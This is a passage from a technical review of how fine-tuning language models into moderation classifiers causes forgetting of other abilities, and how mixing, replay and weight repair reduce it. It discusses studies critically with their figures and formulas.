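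The toxicity result is the closest this literature comes to showing a moderation classifier losing its skill. Training on CommonsenseQA 2.0, which consists of yes-or-no questions, reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 53.1%, barely above chance for two equally common classes. Training on the two tests with four or five options did far less harm. Performance on BBQ, which is multiple-choice, fell most after training on the other multiple-choice tests and least after training on the yes-or-no one. A later task seems to take over the answers of an earlier one in a similar format. Ung and colleagues mention the similarity of formats but did not test its effect in isolation. Whatever the cause, a team that teaches its moderation model a second yes-or-no question, such as whether a post is spam, should retest the model on the first.

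The losses also differed by the group each statement was about. ToxiGen covers 13 demographic groups, and Ung and colleagues define biased forgetting as a group's loss minus the overall loss. Statements about Muslims had the largest loss after training on each of the three general tasks. Accuracy on them fell by about 14 points after the science questions, twice the average, and by about 48 points after CommonsenseQA 2.0, ten points more than the average. Jewish people and Native Americans were also repeatedly among the five worst-affected groups. A classifier could therefore keep an acceptable overall accuracy on clear posts while no longer recognising abuse of one group.

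To explain why some tasks are so fragile, the researchers looked at how sharply the loss on the first task rises when the weights move. If the weights change by $\Delta\theta$ during the second task, the increase is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(H)\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the first task's loss and $\rho(H)$ its largest eigenvalue. A large $\rho(H)$ means that even a small movement in the wrong direction can be costly. The toxicity and bias tasks had much larger values than the general tests, and sharpness accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting. With only six tasks, this is suggestive at best.

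Ung and colleagues then retrained the models on a random 5% of the safety data, about 113 examples, and accuracy returned almost to its original level. This quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had not erased the skill, but it isn't proof, because they don't report how well a model that had never seen the task would learn it from 113 examples.

### Knowledge that instructions no longer reach

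Testing the same knowledge in two ways can show whether a model has lost the knowledge or the ability to use it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, tested whether a model would continue "The capital city of Japan is" with "Tokyo" (the completion form), and whether it would follow an instruction to pick the number of the right city from a list (the instruction form). They ran several general tests in both forms while fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on six tasks in a row, including summarization, Python code and arithmetic. By the end, average accuracy had dropped by 10.2 points in the instruction form and risen by 1.9 points in the completion form.

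The model had retained its factual knowledge but become worse at following instructions. A developer who saw only the instruction scores would have wrongly reported a loss of general knowledge.

An earlier hypothesis by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan offers an explanation. A prompt doesn't name a task in a form that a network can look up, so the model has to infer which task it faces. If $\theta$ stands for a possible task, the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

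$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid x, \theta)\,P(\theta \mid x).$$

Fine-tuning can reduce how well a model performs a task once it has inferred which task to do, or how reliably it infers the right one. Suppose a model answers 80% of general questions correctly when it treats them as questions, and none when it treats them as posts to moderate. If moderation training lowers its chance of inferring the right task from 98% to 70%, its accuracy falls from about 78% to 56%, even though its ability to answer questions hasn't changed.

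*Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* by Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looks for this inferred task inside the network. The method relies on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens. The researchers first gave a model prompts with worked examples of a task and recorded each head's average output. They then shuffled the labels of the examples, which usually made the model fail, and put the recorded output of one head at a time back in. The ten heads that did most to restore the right answer form a set $S$, and the sum of their recorded outputs is the function vector

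$$\theta_T = \sum_{(l,k)\in S}\bar{h}^{T}_{lk},$$

where $\bar{h}^{T}_{lk}$ is the average output of head $k$ in layer $l$ on task $T$. Adding this vector to the model's internal activity can make it perform the task without any examples. The 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues, which calls it an instruction vector, raised accuracy on a commonsense test from 24% to 68% in this way. Removing it from a model that had scored 52% brought the score down to zero.

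In the 2025 study, as scores on a test fell during fine-tuning, the test's vector moved away from the original, and when scores recovered, it tended to move back. Adding a test's original vector to the fine-tuned model raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, by an average of 7.3 points. Subtracting the vector of the newly learned task raised HellaSwag accuracy from 39.5% to 49.1% in one model.

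The subtraction result is more convincing than the addition result. Subtracting a vector supplies no information about the old task, so any ability that reappears must still have been in the weights, whereas an added vector does supply such information and might help even a model that had forgotten nothing. But the researchers tried five layers and reported the best, which makes both gains look somewhat larger than they are, and neither shows that the model fully recovered.

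Their measurements of forgetting are also the most relevant for classifiers. They used LoRA to fine-tune four chat models on a series of tasks that were either all classification or all text-writing. The table shows how many points the average score on four general tests changed, with no examples in the prompt and with five.

| Model | Classification, no examples | Writing, no examples | Classification, five examples | Writing, five examples |
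|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −4.5 | −3.4 | −19.6 | −9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | −5.2 | −10.7 | −8.6 | −16.3 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.8 | −5.2 | −5.9 | −12.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | +2.4 | −5.1 | −4.9 | −12.2 |

Three of the four models forgot less on average after training on classification than after training on writing, and one improved when the prompt had no examples. Scores on some individual tests changed more than these averages. After classification training, Mistral lost about ten points on each of two commonsense tests, but gains on other tests almost offset those losses.

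Every model lost more when the prompt contained worked examples, which normally help. After classification training, Llama 2 7B's score fell by 19.6 points with examples and 4.5 points without them. This makes sense if examples help the model identify the task and training has disrupted that step. A developer who tests a fine-tuned classifier's other abilities only with plain instructions may miss most of the damage.

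If the shift in the vectors causes the forgetting, preventing the shift should also prevent the forgetting. Jiang and colleagues added two penalties to the training loss. One limits changes in the outputs of the heads in $S$, and the other keeps the model's predictions close to those it makes with the function vector added. When Llama 2 7B was trained on the classification tasks, ordinary training cut its score with five examples on a slightly larger set of general tests from 54.4% to 27.7%. With the penalties, the score fell only to 53.2%, and accuracy on the classification tasks rose from 83.8% to 85.5%. The benefit was smaller for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which had lost less under ordinary training.

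### When restoring the format is not enough

Prolonged training can do another kind of damage. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024), Zhang, Cao and colleagues instruction-tuned the base version of Llama 2 for ten epochs. After each epoch, they tried to undo the change by training the tuned model for one epoch on ordinary web text, like the text it had originally learned from. If tuning had only accustomed the model to a different style of text, this should restore its scores.

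To avoid teaching the model anything new during the repair, Zhang and colleagues used only as much web text as there was instruction data, and chose about 40,000 passages that Llama already predicted well and had probably seen before. The restored models regained the old style and predicted a separate sample of web text almost as well as the original did, no matter how many epochs of tuning had come before.

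Restored models from the early epochs of tuning matched or beat the original model's scores on MMLU and ARC. After four epochs for the 7-billion-parameter model, or two for the 13-billion-parameter model, scores stayed below the original's even after restoration. The researchers call the early, recoverable losses pseudo forgetting and the later ones actual forgetting.

As tuning went on, the model also memorised more of its training examples and became more certain of its answers, even as those answers got worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this overconfidence and memorisation cause the permanent losses, although the timing is their only evidence. The losses were modest, a few percentage points at most. A single epoch of web text may also have been too little to restore knowledge that was harder to recover, so "actual" forgetting here means only what this one method failed to restore.

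These experiments began with base models, which had to learn a new format. An instruction-tuned model has already gone through that stage, so lasting losses might begin earlier or later than in a base model. The general lesson is still worrying for small datasets, because developers often train on them for many epochs. Lu and colleagues, for example, allowed up to 15, with early stopping.

### Repairing a model afterwards

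Developers who have kept the starting model can try to remove the damage without further training. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) work with the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, $\Delta = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}}$. They assume that $\Delta$ contains a few strong patterns that serve the new task, plus a large amount of random drift that the training objective did not penalize.

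Singular value decomposition breaks each matrix $\Delta$ into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength $s_i$. Random drift produces many weak patterns of similar strength, so the method discards every pattern below a threshold, which for a square matrix is about 2.86 times the median strength. The remaining patterns add up to a new difference $\Delta^*$, and the repaired weights are $W_{\text{base}} + \Delta^*$.

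Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on seven tasks each and tested them on nine unrelated benchmarks. Of the 126 results, 30 fell by at least three points, 55 rose by at least three, and 41 changed by less than that. They measure healing as the share of a drop in score that a repair recovers. If a score fell from 80% to 60% and a repair brings it back to 76%, the repair has healed 80% of the drop.

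| Method | Damage healed (%) | Unrelated gains kept (%) | Accuracy kept on the trained task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral repair | 80.9 | 73.1 | 97.3 |
| Averaging old and new weights | 76.3 | 55.8 | 97.5 |
| Training with LoRA instead | 85.8 | 4.7 | 94.9 |
| Pruning changes that look harmful | 86.9 | −6.2 | 77.8 |

The spectral repair reversed about four fifths of the damage and lost less than 3% of the accuracy on the trained task. Training with LoRA avoided even more of the damage but also missed nearly all the gains on unrelated tasks, so the LoRA models seem to have changed less in every respect.

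Abro and Tahir have shown that the new skill and most of the damage occupy different parts of the weight change. This is encouraging, since it means that most of the forgetting was not necessary for the learning. The 80.9% does not measure the share of ability that was still stored, because the method has access to the original weights, and restoring all of them would undo 100% of the damage by definition.

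Weight averaging, which reversed about three quarters of the damage here, has worked less reliably elsewhere. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, averaging two versions of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model did not dependably reduce forgetting, and one of the merged models repeated words and phrases without reaching an answer. The researchers suspect that the two versions had become too different. Averaging might therefore suit a short moderation run better than long training on reasoning, but a team would still have to test the merged model.

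### A classifier with two possible answers

Training on "yes" and "no" probably changes an instruction-tuned model's output format very little. For any token $v$ other than the correct one, the derivative of the loss with respect to the token's score is $p_v$, the probability the model gives it. If the prompt asks for only "yes" or "no" and the model already gives these two answers 99% of the probability, the derivatives for all other tokens add up to just 0.01. Training then almost entirely moves probability between "yes" and "no". A base model that gave most of its probability to other tokens would change much more.

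Training a model to give a yes-or-no answer can damage its other abilities even if it has little direct effect on the probabilities of other words, because the answer depends on weights that the whole model shares. Abro and Tahir fine-tuned 14 models on seven tasks, three of which (StrategyQA, BoolQ and RTE) require yes-or-no or similar two-way decisions. In their terms, 13 of the 14 models collapsed on at least one unrelated benchmark, so at least five of the six models trained on these three tasks must have done so.

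None of these studies varied how ambiguous the training examples were. Their results give an idea of how much a model might forget after any fine-tuning for moderation, but not whether disputed posts would cause more forgetting than clear ones.

When a test unrelated to moderation shows a loss, the kind of loss is often clear from the replies. For example, a model might answer 650 of 1,000 general questions correctly before moderation training and 520 afterwards, with 180 of the later replies being a bare "yes" or "no" to questions that call for something else. Of the other 820 replies, 63% would be correct, close to the original 65%, so most of the loss would come from these yes-or-no replies. Another check, which doesn't depend on the format of the reply, is to score the probability of each possible answer, as Jiang and colleagues did with the plain sentences.

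A user who asks for a summary and gets "no" sees the same failure whether the model has lost the ability to summarize or just can't access it. For the developer, an ability that is still there can be much easier to restore. If the team used LoRA and kept the adapter separate from the original weights, it may not need to repair the model. The software can apply the adapter only when it classifies a post and send every other request to the original model.

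## Mixing clear cases back into the training data

Switching off an adapter protects a model's other abilities, but the adapter has to be on whenever the model moderates, so this doesn't help with accuracy on clear posts. The usual remedy is to put clear posts, or a random sample of ordinary ones, back into the training data. Lu and colleagues' results with mixed agreement levels can't show how well this works, because the mixed training sets were almost certainly larger than the single-level ones. Better evidence comes from other tasks, mostly natural language inference.

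### Weights and sampling ratios

Let $L_{\text{hard}}$ be the average loss on the hard examples and $L_{\text{ord}}$ the average loss on ordinary ones. Training on a mixture minimises

$$L_{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{hard}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{ord}},$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 (hard examples only) and 1 (ordinary examples only).

Developers can train on $L_{\text{mix}}$ without computing two losses by filling each place in a batch with an ordinary example with probability $\lambda$ and a hard one otherwise. The batch's gradient is then, on average, the gradient of $L_{\text{mix}}$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, a batch of 32 posts contains about 8 ordinary posts and 24 hard ones. Shuffling $n_o$ ordinary and $n_h$ hard posts together implicitly sets $\lambda = n_o/(n_o+n_h)$, so adding 200 ordinary posts to 1,800 hard ones gives 0.1. To reach 0.5 with the same posts, each ordinary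 post has to appear nine times as often as each hard one, and the model may start to memorise the ordinary ones.

The weight $\lambda$ sets the share of examples, not their influence. Suppose a batch has 16 clear posts and 16 disputed ones, and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on the clear posts and 0.5 on the disputed ones. If each post's pull on the model is one minus that probability, the clear posts have a combined pull of 0.8 and the disputed posts 8, so the clear posts hardly slow the learning. If training lowers the probability on the clear posts to 0.6, their combined pull rises to 6.4, so they counteract forgetting mainly after the model has started to get worse on them.

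Ordinary examples can replace some of the hard examples or be added to them. Adding them makes the training set larger and the run longer, so a better score may come from the extra training rather than the mixing. The ordinary examples can be chosen at random or selected deliberately, but deliberate selection takes more work and should improve results enough to justify it.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

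An older method tests whether hard examples do any harm on their own. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, took models already trained on a standard dataset and trained them further on up to 1,000 examples from a "challenge" set, which other researchers had built to make such models fail. They then tested each model on both the challenge set and the original test set, looking for three outcomes:

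1. The model catches up on the challenge set and keeps its original accuracy. Its first training data probably just lacked such examples.
2. Neither score changes much, which suggests that this type of model can't learn what the challenge set demands.
3. Accuracy on the original test set falls, whatever happens on the challenge set.

The third outcome is forgetting. All three occurred.

| Challenge set | What makes it hard | Gap on the challenge set | Original accuracy |
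|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | Nearly closed | Kept |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | Nearly closed | Kept |
| Spelling errors | Misspelt words | Mostly remained | Kept |
| Length mismatch | Five meaningless phrases added to the first sentence | Mostly remained | Kept |
| Numerical reasoning | Statements about quantities | Closed | Fell |
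| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence added to a passage | About 60% closed | Fell |

One network closed over 90% of the gap on word overlap and negation with only 100 examples. It also needed only 100 to close the whole gap on numerical reasoning, which seems too few to learn arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules about wording could classify 82% of the numerical reasoning set. For instance, when the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", the label was nearly always "neutral". A network that learns this rule will misapply it to ordinary sentences.

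They also warn that a challenge set dominated by one label can produce the third outcome by itself, since the network may just learn to give that label. Disputed posts have a milder version of this problem because they include a larger share of offensive posts than ordinary traffic does. Some of the measured forgetting may also have been avoidable. The researchers reported whichever learning rate scored best on the challenge set, and a lower rate might have caused less forgetting.

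The same pattern appeared in a larger model. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) trained RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered examples of reasoning about tables. Accuracy improved on altered test examples and fell on the original tests.

None of these experiments mixed clear cases back into the training data, but their results show when a developer might consider it. Llama showed no forgetting after fine-tuning on weak-agreement tweets, so it didn't need clear tweets to prevent forgetting, though adding them could still have produced a larger gain.

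### Questions written to fool a model

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) compared hard and ordinary data. The researchers randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages either in the normal way or with a model answering each question. Workers in the second group earned a bonus for each question the model got wrong. The researchers then took equal numbers of standard questions and questions the model had answered incorrectly from each passage.

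The table shows how often BERT's answer exactly matched the reference answer, in per cent. The original questions come from an existing dataset.

| Training questions | Number | Tested on original | Tested on fooling | Tested on standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23,100 | 73.3 | 0.0 | 32.5 |
| Original | 11,300 | 66.1 | 8.4 | 33.1 |
| Fooling | 11,300 | 34.5 | 34.4 | 47.5 |
| Standard | 11,300 | 48.6 | 33.6 | 68.6 |
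| Original and fooling | 34,400 | 72.2 | 39.9 | 52.6 |
| Original and standard | 34,400 | 72.1 | 33.4 | 69.0 |

(The zero is there by construction, because the fooling questions are the ones that this very model got wrong.)

A model trained only on fooling questions scored 31.6 points lower on the original questions than one trained on the same number of originals. More than half of that gap came from the change of source, since training on standard questions from the same pool of workers already gave a score 17.5 points lower. The difficulty of the fooling questions accounts for the other 14.1 points. BERT can't answer these kinds of questions before fine-tuning, so the gaps reflect smaller gains rather than forgetting.

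Adding the original questions back nearly eliminated the shortfall. Both mixtures came within about a point of the originals alone, so the fooling questions did no more damage than the standard ones when mixed with the originals. This comparison is fair because the two mixtures are the same size. Each mixture is three times as large as the set of fooling questions alone, so comparing a mixture with that set is unfair.

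Hard questions may not be worth collecting even if the model still scores well on the original ones. On 11 of 12 datasets from other sources, BERT scored higher after training on the original questions plus standard questions than after training on the originals plus questions written to fool a model. The exception was DROP, whose questions people had also written to fool a model.

Kaushik and colleagues also tried training on a random sample of everything the second group wrote, including the questions the model had answered correctly. This usually gave better results than training only on the questions it got wrong. A moderation team that asks people to look for posts its classifier gets wrong should therefore probably keep the failed attempts as training data.

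### A fresh sample in every epoch

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, December 2025) reports the clearest case of mixing preventing real forgetting. The study started with ELECTRA-Small, a small BERT-type classifier trained on SNLI. Models can do well on SNLI without comparing the two sentences in each example, because the wording of the second often reveals the label. In the training data, for example, whenever the second sentence contains "nobody is", the label is "contradiction". A version of the classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

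To remove these giveaways, a language model made small changes to the first sentence so that the same second sentence needed a different label. For example, one first sentence now has two boys jumping on a trampoline inside, which contradicts "The boys are outside." Two language models checked each new example, and Román Jaimes kept only those both accepted. The contrast set combines the originals with their altered versions, so a phrase like "nobody is" no longer predicts the label.

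The training procedure, called dynamic balanced sampling, works as follows:

1. Start with the classifier already trained on SNLI's roughly 550,000 examples.
2. Fix a contrast set of 29,262 examples, half of them originals and half altered.
3. At the start of an epoch, draw 29,262 examples at random from the SNLI training data.
4. Combine the two sets and train on all 58,524 examples once.
5. Discard the random sample, draw a new one and repeat, for three epochs in all.

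This corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$ in the mixed objective. The table's last column shows how often the classifier got both an original and its altered version right. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Original SNLI | Contrast set | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Contrast set only | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Contrast set and fresh SNLI samples | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

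Training on the contrast set alone lowered the score on ordinary examples by 5.3 points. The validation set has about 10,000 of these examples, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.3 points, so chance in the choice of examples can't explain the drop. The score fell even though the learning rate was a fiftieth of that used in the first round of training. Mixing clear cases back in prevented about four fifths of the drop and did not measurably lower the score on the contrast set.

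The mixed run had twice as many examples per epoch as the unmixed run, and so twice as many weight updates. This is less of a problem than in the tweet experiment, because longer training on the contrast set seems to make the forgetting worse. When Román Jaimes varied the amount of data, ordinary accuracy fell steadily as the contrast set grew without mixing, but stayed near 88.4% with mixing. A team limited to a fixed number of training examples would still have to give up half of its hard examples to make room for clear ones. That might not lower accuracy on the contrast set much here, since the gains were levelling off by the end.

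It's less clear that drawing a new sample each epoch matters. The study has no run with one fixed sample, or with ordinary examples chosen by some criterion. Over three epochs, the rotating sample covers at most 88,000 examples, or 16% of SNLI. The classifier had already trained on all of them, so one fixed sample might have been enough to prevent forgetting.

Some of the apparent forgetting may also come from a shift in class balance. A third of SNLI's examples are labeled "neutral", but only a sixth of the contrast set is, because none of the altered versions is neutral. Mixing raised that share to a quarter. If a classifier had only become less likely to answer "neutral", multiplying the odds of "neutral" against each of the other labels by 2.5 could recover some accuracy without any retraining. Román Jaimes doesn't report accuracy by label, which would have shown how much of the drop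 this shift explains.

### How much ordinary data to add

An equal mixture is a natural starting point, but the best ratio could be quite different. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) reported results for several ratios in *Learning What to Fail On*. They started with a RoBERTa classifier trained on SNLI. A large language model wrote new second sentences for SNLI examples, and the researchers kept a new example only if the classifier got it wrong and three other language models agreed on the intended label. They sorted these failures into types, and a learned policy chose which types to train on.

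The table gives accuracy in per cent on SNLI, ANLI and MultiNLI (also called MNLI).

| Training | SNLI | ANLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 88.48 | 75.04 | 54.67 |
| Failures only (ratio 0) | 90.54 | 79.12 | 69.21 |
| Ratio 1 | 90.78 | 80.43 | 69.37 |
| Ratio 2 | 92.33 | 80.67 | 70.59 |
| Ratio 3 | 92.41 | 80.89 | 69.81 |
| Ratio 4 | 92.60 | 80.95 | 71.99 |

The highest ratio was best on all three tests, but most of the improvement on SNLI occurred by ratio 2. Raising the ratio from 2 to 4 added 0.27 points there, about one standard error. On MultiNLI, the score dipped at ratio 3 and then rose again. The researchers also tested the method on fact-checking but did not vary the ratio.

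Kazoom and colleagues trained a classifier only on failures, and it beat the starting model on every test, including the ordinary SNLI examples. They present mixing as protection against catastrophic forgetting, but their results show no forgetting without it. Mixing made the gain larger, as it did in the tweet experiment.

The paper's formula defines the best mixture as one original example for every four failures, but part of its appendix has four originals for every failure. *VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives both ratios on the same page. Four originals per failure is much more plausible, because the formula keeps all of SNLI's roughly 550,000 examples and would need about 2.2 million failures, whereas the pipeline produced fewer than 13,000 usable ones. On this reading the best $\lambda$ was 0.8, and nobody knows whether a higher value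 would have been better.

It also means the largest mixture was probably five times the size of the failures-only set. Neither version of the work includes a run that kept the total number of examples fixed, or one that only continued training on the original examples, so we can't use the curve to separate the effect of the proportions from that of the extra data.

The evidence that the failures need careful selection is also weak. According to the 2026 paper, choosing types of failure at random instead of with the learned policy lowers SNLI accuracy from 92.60% to 89.70%. But the 2025 version had no learned policy, and its accuracies are identical to the 2026 paper's at every ratio. The original examples seem to have been an ordinary sample, and neither version compares them with selected ones.

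These results don't establish a single best proportion. Replacing a tenth of an ambiguous subset with easy examples was enough to get RoBERTa learning in the 2020 data-map experiments, but accuracy on ordinary cases may require broader coverage. A moderation team could reasonably start with 50% clear posts and try a larger share if accuracy on them still falls.

### Predicting which examples an update will break

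Replaying random ordinary examples is inefficient, because the model would have remembered most of them anyway. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) tried to predict which old examples a model would forget and to replay only those. They worked with instruction-tuned models of 0.4 to 3 billion weights. Whenever a model answered a new question wrongly, they fine-tuned it on that question for a fixed 30 or 100 steps, which corrected the answer more than 95% of the time. They then tested the model on 3,600 examples from 36 older tasks. It typically failed 1% to 10% of the examples it had previously answered correctly.

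The broken examples often had no visible connection to the corrected one. In one case, after the researchers corrected a model's answer to a multiple-choice question about research methods, the model stopped labeling "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" as duplicates.

This happens because of the scores the model gives to possible next words. In the research-methods question, "not" and "duplicates" had no real chance of being the answer, so nothing stopped their scores from drifting during the correction.

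| Score of the word | Corrected question: before | After | Old example: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" | −6.05 | −9.43 | −2.30 | −2.56 |
| "Duplicates" | −6.24 | −10.02 | −2.23 | −2.63 |

About a tenth of the drift carried over to the old example. "Duplicates" had led there by only 0.07 and now trailed by 0.07, so the answer flipped. The same shift would not have changed the answer if the lead had been larger than 0.14.

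For small updates, a first-order approximation describes how the drift carries over. If $x_i$ is the corrected example, $x_j$ the old one and $\Delta f$ the change in scores, then

$$\Delta f(x_j) \approx \Theta(x_j,x_i)\,\Theta(x_i,x_i)^{-1}\,\Delta f(x_i).$$

Each $\Theta$ is a matrix that compares the gradients of two examples, and computing it for a whole language model is too expensive. Jin and Ren therefore corrected many errors separately, recorded which old examples broke each time, and trained a small model $h$ to turn every example into a vector. Their best forecast is

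$$P(x_j \text{ breaks}) = \sigma\bigl(h(x_j)\cdot h(x_i) + b_j\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability and $b_j$ reflects how often $x_j$ broke in the recorded updates.

The forecasts were only moderately accurate. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of BART0, their smallest model, the forecasts had an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.56 for a rule that flags examples with a history of being forgotten. For the FLAN-T5 model with 780 million weights, the scores were 0.52 and 0.48. Much of the risk of forgetting evidently depends on the old example, regardless of what the model is learning.

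Even so, replaying the flagged examples worked very well. The table shows the relative loss on old examples, in per cent, after the models corrected a series of errors one by one.

| Replayed examples | BART0 | FLAN-T5, 780M, LoRA | FLAN-T5, 780M, all weights | FLAN-T5, 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.27 | 5.46 | 3.30 | 4.38 |
| Random | 5.77 | 3.27 | 1.13 | 1.91 |
| Often broken before | 4.65 | 1.49 | 0.63 | 1.20 |
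| Forecast to break | 1.63 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Actually broken | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

Every replay method used the same number of old examples, so the results compare chosen examples directly with random ones. The chosen examples worked better each time. Random replay prevented 38% to 66% of the loss, and forecasting prevented 82% to 97%. The models kept their corrections about as well as they did without replay, or better. These losses were measured on the same pool that supplied the replayed examples, but Jin and Ren report the same trends on separate validation data.

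The method in the last row of the table, rerunning every old example after each correction, is impractical when a large model needs frequent corrections. But a moderation team may not need a forecast, because a classifier that generates one token per verdict can check several thousand clear posts after a pilot run with little compute. The team can then add the posts whose verdicts changed from right to wrong to the training data for the next run, and measure clear-case accuracy on separate held-out posts.

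This kind of replay doesn't need labels. Jin and Ren trained the model to reproduce the starting model's outputs on the replayed examples, a technique called distillation. This can stop a classifier from falling below its starting accuracy on clear posts, but it also preserves the starting model's mistakes. Llama misclassified about 15% of the unanimous tweets before fine-tuning. Training on real labels for such tweets cut that to 11%, while distillation would have kept it near 15%.

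### Leaving out the hard cases

The opposite imbalance can be just as harmful. In *CURaTE*, Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) built a filter that makes a chatbot refuse questions about information someone has asked it to forget. A small model turns each question into a vector, and the filter blocks a question if its vector is close enough to that of a stored request. They trained the model on pairs of paraphrases, which should match, and pairs that should not. In the full version, the non-matching pairs were hard negatives, meaning questions with similar wording but different meanings. A comparison run instead paired questions with random, unrelated ones. Both runs used 18,000 pairs.

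| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.783 | 0.939 | 0.849 |
| Random non-matching pairs | 0.581 | 0.998 | 0.730 |
| Hard negatives | 0.901 | 0.931 | 0.914 |

Training on easy negatives made the filter worse than no training. Its recall (the share of forbidden questions it caught) became almost perfect, but its precision (the share of blocked questions that were forbidden) fell by 20 points. At these rates, a filter that receives 1,000 forbidden questions also blocks about 720 harmless ones, compared with 260 before training and 100 after training with hard negatives. Unrelated questions are so easy to tell apart that the model could fit the easy negatives while treating any question on a similar subject as a match.

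Since recall rose as precision fell, a stricter threshold might have recovered part of the loss. Bae and colleagues also did not test a mixture of easy and hard negatives, so their result doesn't indicate how many easy ones the training data can safely include. It does suggest that a moderation classifier trained only on plain abuse and friendly chat could learn to flag every swear word, and that a test set of equally clear posts would not reveal the mistake.

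## Replaying general data to protect other abilities

Training on clear posts can keep a classifier accurate on them, but it doesn't include practice in summarising articles or writing code. To protect such abilities, developers replay general data, which is ordinary text or instructions with good responses, unrelated to moderation. A small amount often prevents most of the forgetting, though sometimes the model then learns less of the new task.

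### A customer-comment classifier

The published case closest to a moderation classifier is AWS's own test of Nova Forge, a service it sells for fine-tuning Amazon's Nova models. *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (2026) describes the test. AWS staff fine-tuned all the weights of two models to sort customer comments into 1,420 categories, using 14,511 comments for training and 861 for testing. They used MMLU to check general knowledge.

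| Model | Training data | F1 on comments | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | None | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Comments only | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 75% comments, 25% general data | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-30B | Comments only | 0.56 | 0.004 |

Replay preserved 27 of the 28 MMLU points that Nova would otherwise have lost, but it also reduced the model's F1 gain by about a third. The post's summary highlights a 17-point F1 improvement and near-baseline MMLU scores, but no single model achieved both.

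Qwen's MMLU score is far below the 25% that guessing would give, so lost knowledge alone can't explain it. In AWS's example, the model answers an algebra question by filling in the form meant for customer comments, including a field for the customer's emotion. Some of Nova's drop may also be due to format. AWS tested only one mixture. It doesn't say whether the mixed run included as many customer comments as the unmixed one, so the smaller F1 gain may simply reflect less training on comments.

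### Replaying text or penalising drift

With either form of replay, training minimises a sum of two losses,

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}},$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task and $\lambda$ sets how much the old material counts. In ordinary replay, $L_{\text{replay}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss on old text.

The alternative is to penalise changes in the model's predictions on old text. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the model in training, the penalty is the KL divergence

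$$L_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_t\sum_v \pi_0(v \mid x_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(v \mid x_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x_{<t})},$$

where $x$ is a replayed text, $t$ a position in it and $v$ any token that could come next.

Ordinary replay trains the model further on the replayed text, while the KL penalty only corrects drift from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gave a word in the replayed text a probability of 0.3. Ordinary replay pushes that word's score up with a strength of $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$ from the first update, although the model has forgotten nothing yet. The KL penalty pushes with a strength of $\pi_0 - \pi$, the word's starting probability minus its current one, which is zero at first. If fine-tuning lowers the probability to 0.2, the penalty pushes the score back up with a strength of 0.1.

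The choice between ordinary replay and a KL penalty matters when the replayed text differs from the model's original training data. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a hardware description language. Llama's pretraining data is private, so they replayed text from OLMo 3's training data instead. Ordinary replay of this text caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn a second new kind of text. The KL penalty on the same text almost eliminated the forgetting.

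A developer can also apply the penalty to the new task's own prompts. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) combined this with replaying open web text. They report that LoRA training on small datasets can badly damage Qwen models' general knowledge, and that their combination nearly eliminates the damage without slowing the learning.

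However, such a penalty on moderation prompts works against the changes the developer wants. It is strongest on hard posts, where the model most needs correcting. Applying the penalty to general text instead avoids this conflict.

One reason to penalise drift on the new task is that Shenfeld and colleagues found that this drift predicts forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate correlation between drift and forgetting on one dataset, but on another dataset, of biomedical questions, models that drifted further often forgot less. Each correlation comes from only six runs, so neither result is firm.

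### How much one per cent achieves

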